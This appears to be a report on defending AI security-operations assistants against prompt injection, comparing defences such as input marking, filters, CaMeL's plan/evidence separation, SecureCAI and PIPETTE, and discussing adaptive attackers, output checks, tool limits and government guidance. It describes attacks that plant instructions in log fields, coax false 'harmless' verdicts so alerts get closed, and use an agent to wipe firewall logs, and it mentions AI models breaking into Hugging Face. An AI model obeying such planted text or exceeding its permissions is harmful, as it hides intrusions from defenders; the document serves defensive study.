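Anthropic's verification programme is meant to make stolen access less useful. Defense Access currently allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will not allow even those. An expiry date helps against a thief who wants to resell a key or use it for weeks, but much less against a fast attack, such as one ShinyHunters break-in that went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

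An attacker who steals a SOC analyst's account can also use the company's own security tools against it. The intruder could ask an assistant which alerts are still open, which machines have no monitoring, or whether anyone has investigated a certain address. Analysts ask such questions every day, so a filter that looks for requests to write malware would be unlikely to block them. The intruder could then use the answers to decide where to hide and when to leave.

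The intruder might also be able to change what the tool does by giving a false correction to an agent like Microsoft's. If the account also had permission to close alerts, the intruder could close the alerts about the intrusion one at a time, with a plausible reason for each.

A dishonest employee could do all of this without stealing anything, and would already know which questions and corrections seem normal. The employer is more likely than the model's provider to notice, because it knows which cases each analyst is working on. For example, it could investigate why someone assigned to phishing reports keeps asking the model about alerts on the payroll server. The developers' reports document stolen keys in detail but don't describe any misuse by employees, so how often it happens is unclear.

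## Defences that apply across security tools

A security team can add defences at four points: the model's input, its training, its output and the actions that follow. Defences at the first two points make the model harder to fool. Defences at the last two limit the harm when an attacker succeeds, and the team needs them because all the input and training defences tested so far let some attacks through.

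### Marking and filtering the input

The easiest defence is to mark which text came from outside. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with other defences on Qwen3 4B, a small open model acting as an office assistant with tools for tasks such as email and banking. The table shows average results across five kinds of fixed planted text, each tried on 420 tasks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed during attacks | User's tasks completed without attacks |
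|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Marks around outside text | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| User's request repeated after outside text | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard, a filter | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard, another filter | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL, which separates planning from outside text | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE, which trains the model to resist | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

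Marking untrusted text did little on its own. It failed most clearly against attacks whose planted text imitated the model's chat format, which succeeded 45.7% of the time with marks and 46.2% without. Marking helped more in the log experiments, where the prompt also warned the model not to trust the marked text.

The filters stopped more attacks, but they discarded the whole email or document, including the parts the agent needed. Filters also miss many attacks. In *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026), a rule-based filter caught only 3 of 20 injections planted in raw log fields, though its designers meant it as a first layer for known patterns. Because filters can delete evidence, a SOC should keep the original and filter only the copy that the model reads.

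### Separating the plan from the evidence

A more thorough approach is to keep hostile text away from the model that decides what to do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The planning model receives the user's request but no outside material. It writes a plan in the form of a short computer program.
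2. The interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When a step involves untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer with a tag that records its source, and the text can't send instructions back to the planning model.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call, its inputs and their tags against a policy, then allows or blocks it.

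*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the set of office tasks used for the table above, with comparable task performance. He and colleagues found a larger drop in performance, perhaps because a model as small as Qwen3 4B often writes poor plans. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the drop will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

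### What a SOC assistant could no longer do

Suppose an analyst asks an assistant built this way to investigate the alert about the online shop, where someone put a database command in a page address. The planning model sees the request and the alert's number, but none of the log text. It might write this plan:

1. Fetch the alert and take the source address that the server recorded.
2. Find all log entries from that address in the past day.
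3. For each entry, ask the quarantined model whether the page address contains a database command, and accept only "yes", "no" or "unclear".
4. Put the answers in a report, next to the original entries, for the analyst.

Suppose an attacker puts an instruction for the assistant to close the alert in one browser name, and a fake fault report like the one in GhostJacking in another. The plan has no step that closes alerts, changes DNS records, disconnects machines or sends data outside the company, and the planted text can't add one.

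A prompt injection can still make a quarantined model answer "no" when the right answer is "yes". *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of designs that use a quarantined model, explains that the injection can't add a tool call, but the plan then uses the wrong answer.

This matters a lot if the analyst asks the assistant to close the alert when it finds nothing. The plan then has a step such as "if every answer is no, close the alert", and the attacker only has to make every answer no. The tags may not help, because the closing step's only input is the alert number, which is trusted. The same analysis finds that tags that track data, but not the choices that depend on it, aren't enough for every plan. Separation therefore protects a SOC much better against a hijacked agent than against a false negative, which is what most attackers want. A safer plan would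 let the assistant close an alert only on evidence that the attacker couldn't have written.

A model's report can also carry an attack to its reader. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a quarantined model's draft could contain new injections aimed at the user's colleagues. In a security operations centre (SOC), the next reader might be a response agent, which is a reason to have the quarantined model answer "yes" or "no" instead of writing a summary.

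The main drawback is reduced flexibility. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that strict separation can't handle tasks where the untrusted text specifies what to do next. Investigations often change direction because of something in a log. The planning model can allow for some of these changes, for example by including a general step that searches the logs of any machine named in the results. If the plan doesn't cover a change, the assistant would have to stop and ask the analyst to approve a new one.

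*Learning to Inject* (2026) suggests that training models to confirm sensitive operations could be an effective defence. In its experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which disrupted a test that expected immediate action.

### SecureCAI

In January 2026 Ali and colleagues introduced SecureCAI, which trains a model for security work. They wrote five principles, such as not carrying out commands in the material the model analyses and not playing down a threat because of instructions there. The model criticised and revised its own answers according to these principles. It then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on examples of unsafe answers to avoid.

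In the SecureCAI paper's tests, the method reduced the attack success rate from 80.4% for the original model to 4.3%, a relative reduction of 94.7%. Average performance on ordinary log, phishing and malware tasks rose from 91.5% to 95.1%, while a filter tested for comparison lowered it to 75.0%. SecureCAI also made answers about 23% slower.

The 4.3% failure rate may be too low, because the model may have already seen the test attacks during training. The model trained on 51,750 pairs of answers and the main test used 51,750 attacks, the same number as in the only attack dataset the paper describes. Ali and colleagues don't describe a split between training and test data. A better figure is 7.9%, the average for four kinds of attack they kept out of training. A model trained on more general principles failed 50.5% of the time on those attacks, so SecureCAI's training seems to help with unfamiliar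 ones.

The evidence that SecureCAI withstands adaptive attackers is weaker. The researchers list attacks designed to evade it among their tests but give no separate success rate for them. Instead, they report that an "adherence score" stayed above 0.92 under the strongest attacks. This score measures how closely an encoded version of the answer resembles encoded versions of the principles, so an answer could score well and still call malware harmless. The researchers also used the score to choose the better answer in each training pair, so a high score partly reflects that training.

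These results would be hard for others to check because the paper doesn't name the original model. The printed training formula also has a sign error that, taken literally, would make unsafe answers more likely. This is probably a typo, but it leaves readers unsure what the researchers ran. One of the principles also bars the model from reconstructing malicious code, even for defensive exercises, which may hinder malware analysts, who often need to do that.

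### Why more training attacks can give a worse defence

He and colleagues tested the common assumption that training on a larger collection of successful attacks produces a more resistant agent. They used two existing tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which learn to write planted text by trial and error. Across 560 practice tasks with Qwen3 4B, PISmith hijacked the agent at least once in 68.8% of tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33.4% and collected 4,282.

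The researchers trained one copy of the agent on each collection, rewarding it when it finished the user's task without obeying the planted text. They then tested both agents against three new attacks on 40 different tasks. The most successful attack hijacked the agent trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on the smaller one.

Their explanation is that many of the 7,132 attacks were the same trick in different words. Once a tool has fooled the agent by saying the user's task is already finished, it can keep collecting rewards by repeating that claim. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could satisfy the measure by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such variations might resist one trick and remain vulnerable to others.

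To measure how varied the attacks were, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each one worked, then reduced the descriptions to a set of basic strategies. A second score, from 0 to 1, measured how well those strategies explained attacks from a separate set. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early. The researchers' own tool, which was given an extra reward for successful attacks that the known strategies didn't explain, reached about 0.60. The agent trained on its attacks did best, with a worst result of 20.0%, even though that collection was the largest, at 8,299 attacks, so size alone wasn't the problem.

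The rates of 47.5% and 27.5% represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, and a gap of eight could be due to chance. In three further comparisons, which added a second model and a second training method, the larger collection did worse twice and better once, each time by only one or two tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the rates describe known weak spots. The researchers also haven't checked their variety score against human judgement. The study is a good reason not to judge a defence by the number of attacks in its training, but it doesn't show that larger collections usually make agents weaker.

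The training method made a bigger difference than the collection. When the agent instead learned to copy its own actions from attack-free runs, the same 7,132 attacks gave a worst result of 12.5%, or five tasks rather than 19. But the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks, 53.6% compared with 60.8% under the first method.

PIPETTE combines the more varied attacks with a third method, which teaches the agent to check whether outside text contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. The second check should help against GhostJacking if the user didn't ask for DNS changes. It may help less with triage, because when an analyst asks whether an alert is harmless, answering "yes" serves the request even if the agent was persuaded by the attacker's cover story.

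### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A defence can do very well against a fixed list of attacks and much worse against an attacker who keeps revising them. He et al. tested several trained defences under both conditions. Their adaptive attacker had up to 248 attempts per task and used the agent's responses to improve the next attempt.

| Model | Trained defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attack |
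|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 13.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | None | 17.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | SecOPD | 0.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Built-in training only | 47.3% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | PIPETTE | 2.2% | 10.0% |

On the fixed attacks, SecOPD and PIPETTE look equally good. Against the adaptive attacker, SecOPD failed on 12 of 40 tasks and PIPETTE on two. The fixed and adaptive tests used different sets of tasks, so the rise from one column to the next isn't entirely due to adaptation. The defences can still be compared within each column.

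Even these adaptive results probably understate the risk. The attacker was a small model with 4 billion parameters, and its prompts contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. A criminal who had bought the defended product could use a stronger model, study how the defence works and make more attempts. The researchers say attacks with a larger budget might succeed more often.

Help Net Security suggests asking vendors how many distinct techniques they tested, how well the agent resisted hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its job. A security team should also ask whether the tests counted false verdicts as well as forbidden actions.

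### Checking the answer

Defences on the output guard against the model being wrong. Restricting the model to a fixed set of answers makes a missing verdict easy to spot, and requiring evidence that the attacker didn't write can expose a false "harmless" verdict. But if software looks for evidence of an approved test in the company's own records, an attacker who can edit those records may still get through, and genuine tests that nobody recorded will cause false alarms.

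A second detector can catch some of the attacks the model misses, but the team has to decide what to do when the two disagree. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000,000 events each day are attacks, and their planted text cuts the model's detection rate to 30%. Suppose a conventional rule catches half of the attacks, has the same 1% false-alarm rate as the model, and makes errors independently of it.

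| When the system raises an alert | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags the event | 70 | 9,999 |
| Either detector flags it | 35 | 19,898 |
| Both detectors flag it | 85 | 100 |

Alerting when either detector flags an event halves the missed attacks but adds about 9,900 false alarms a day, which would take analysts about 825 hours to review at five minutes each. Alerting only when both flag it almost eliminates false alarms but misses even more attacks than using the model alone. A practical compromise is to alert when either flags an event, but to investigate first the events that both flagged and those that the model judged harmless based on text the attacker wrote.

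Deleting suspicious text can seem to avoid this choice, since it may reduce missed attacks without adding alerts, but the cost is lost evidence.

### Limiting what the tool can do

Limits on what a tool can do still work when the model is completely fooled. The most detailed official advice on this is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote. It gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and has permission to change almost any file. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend keeping agents in isolated environments where they can't write to logs.

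They also recommend separate roles for agents that read and agents that act. In a SOC, one agent could search logs without being able to change anything, and a second could block addresses. The second agent would receive only an address and a reason from a fixed list, never raw log text. The reading agent might still pass on the wrong address, so the acting agent also needs a rule like Nguyen's, under which it accepts only details from trusted log fields.

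Temporary credentials reduce what an attacker can steal, and a list of forbidden actions can protect critical machines such as domain controllers. Limiting how many machines an agent can isolate in an hour would contain a mistake, but it would also slow the response to a fast-spreading attack. Checks on individual commands are less dependable, though Shah found that they partially succeed because dangerous commands often contain recognisable patterns.

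None of these limits stops a tool from giving an analyst the wrong verdict.

### Does human approval help?

A person who sees only the model's summary can still catch an action that makes no sense, such as the DNS change in GhostJacking. They are much less likely to catch a false "harmless" verdict, because the summary may leave out the attack and repeat the attacker's explanation for everything else. Their approval then adds no new information, and it may make matters worse if others assume that someone has checked the evidence.

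Human review is more useful if the analyst sees information the attacker couldn't have written. Ordinary software, not the model, should assemble the approval screen. The screen could show the exact action and its target, the original log entry with the attacker's fields marked, the facts the server recorded, and any matching record of an approved test. The model's summary could come last, so that it doesn't influence how the analyst reads the rest.

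Human approval takes time, and people who approve hundreds of similar requests tend to stop reading them. Approval therefore suits rare, serious steps such as isolating a server, but it can't cover every event that a tool marks as harmless.

Analysts would rarely catch missed attacks by checking cleared events at random. In the illustration, the model clears about 990,000 events a day, including 70 attacks, so a random check of 1,000 cleared events would have only about a 7% chance of finding even one attack. Analysts would do better to check cleared events that another detector flagged or whose text includes a claim that someone approved the activity.

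### Official guidance

Government advice on this subject does exist. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), published in May, is specifically about AI in security work. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* names agencies from Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand as co-authors. The guidance tells organisations to:

- protect AI systems against prompt injection when they feed them logs and other evidence
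- require human approval for actions that have a high impact or change a system
- let AI act alone only if the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible
- test tools in their own environment, with noisy data and malicious activity
- plan how to keep working if the AI fails or someone compromises it.

This is sensible, but it leaves unclear whether a tool should close alerts on its own. Closing an alert is narrow and reversible, so a team could reasonably allow it. But if the alert was real, it might stay closed until the intruder has finished. The guidance even describes a SOC that gradually comes to trust its platform to suppress false positives, without mentioning that attackers might exploit this trust.

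It is also hard to reconcile with the six-agency advice from the same month to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A SOC's logs are sensitive and its mistakes can be serious, so a strict reading would rule out most security agents. The guidance on cyber defence, by contrast, suggests that AI could run several incident responses in parallel at machine speed, with people overseeing the high-impact decisions.

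In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to start with lower-risk uses and said organisations should be able to interrupt an agent and reverse its actions where necessary. In August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026).

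In September the NCSC published a way to estimate how risky a defensive action is, so that teams can automate the safest actions first. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the safest actions often advise a person instead of changing a system. Dave Chismon of the NCSC told defenders that more research is needed on how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk. The risk of automated advice depends on whether the person receiving it can check it against the original evidence.
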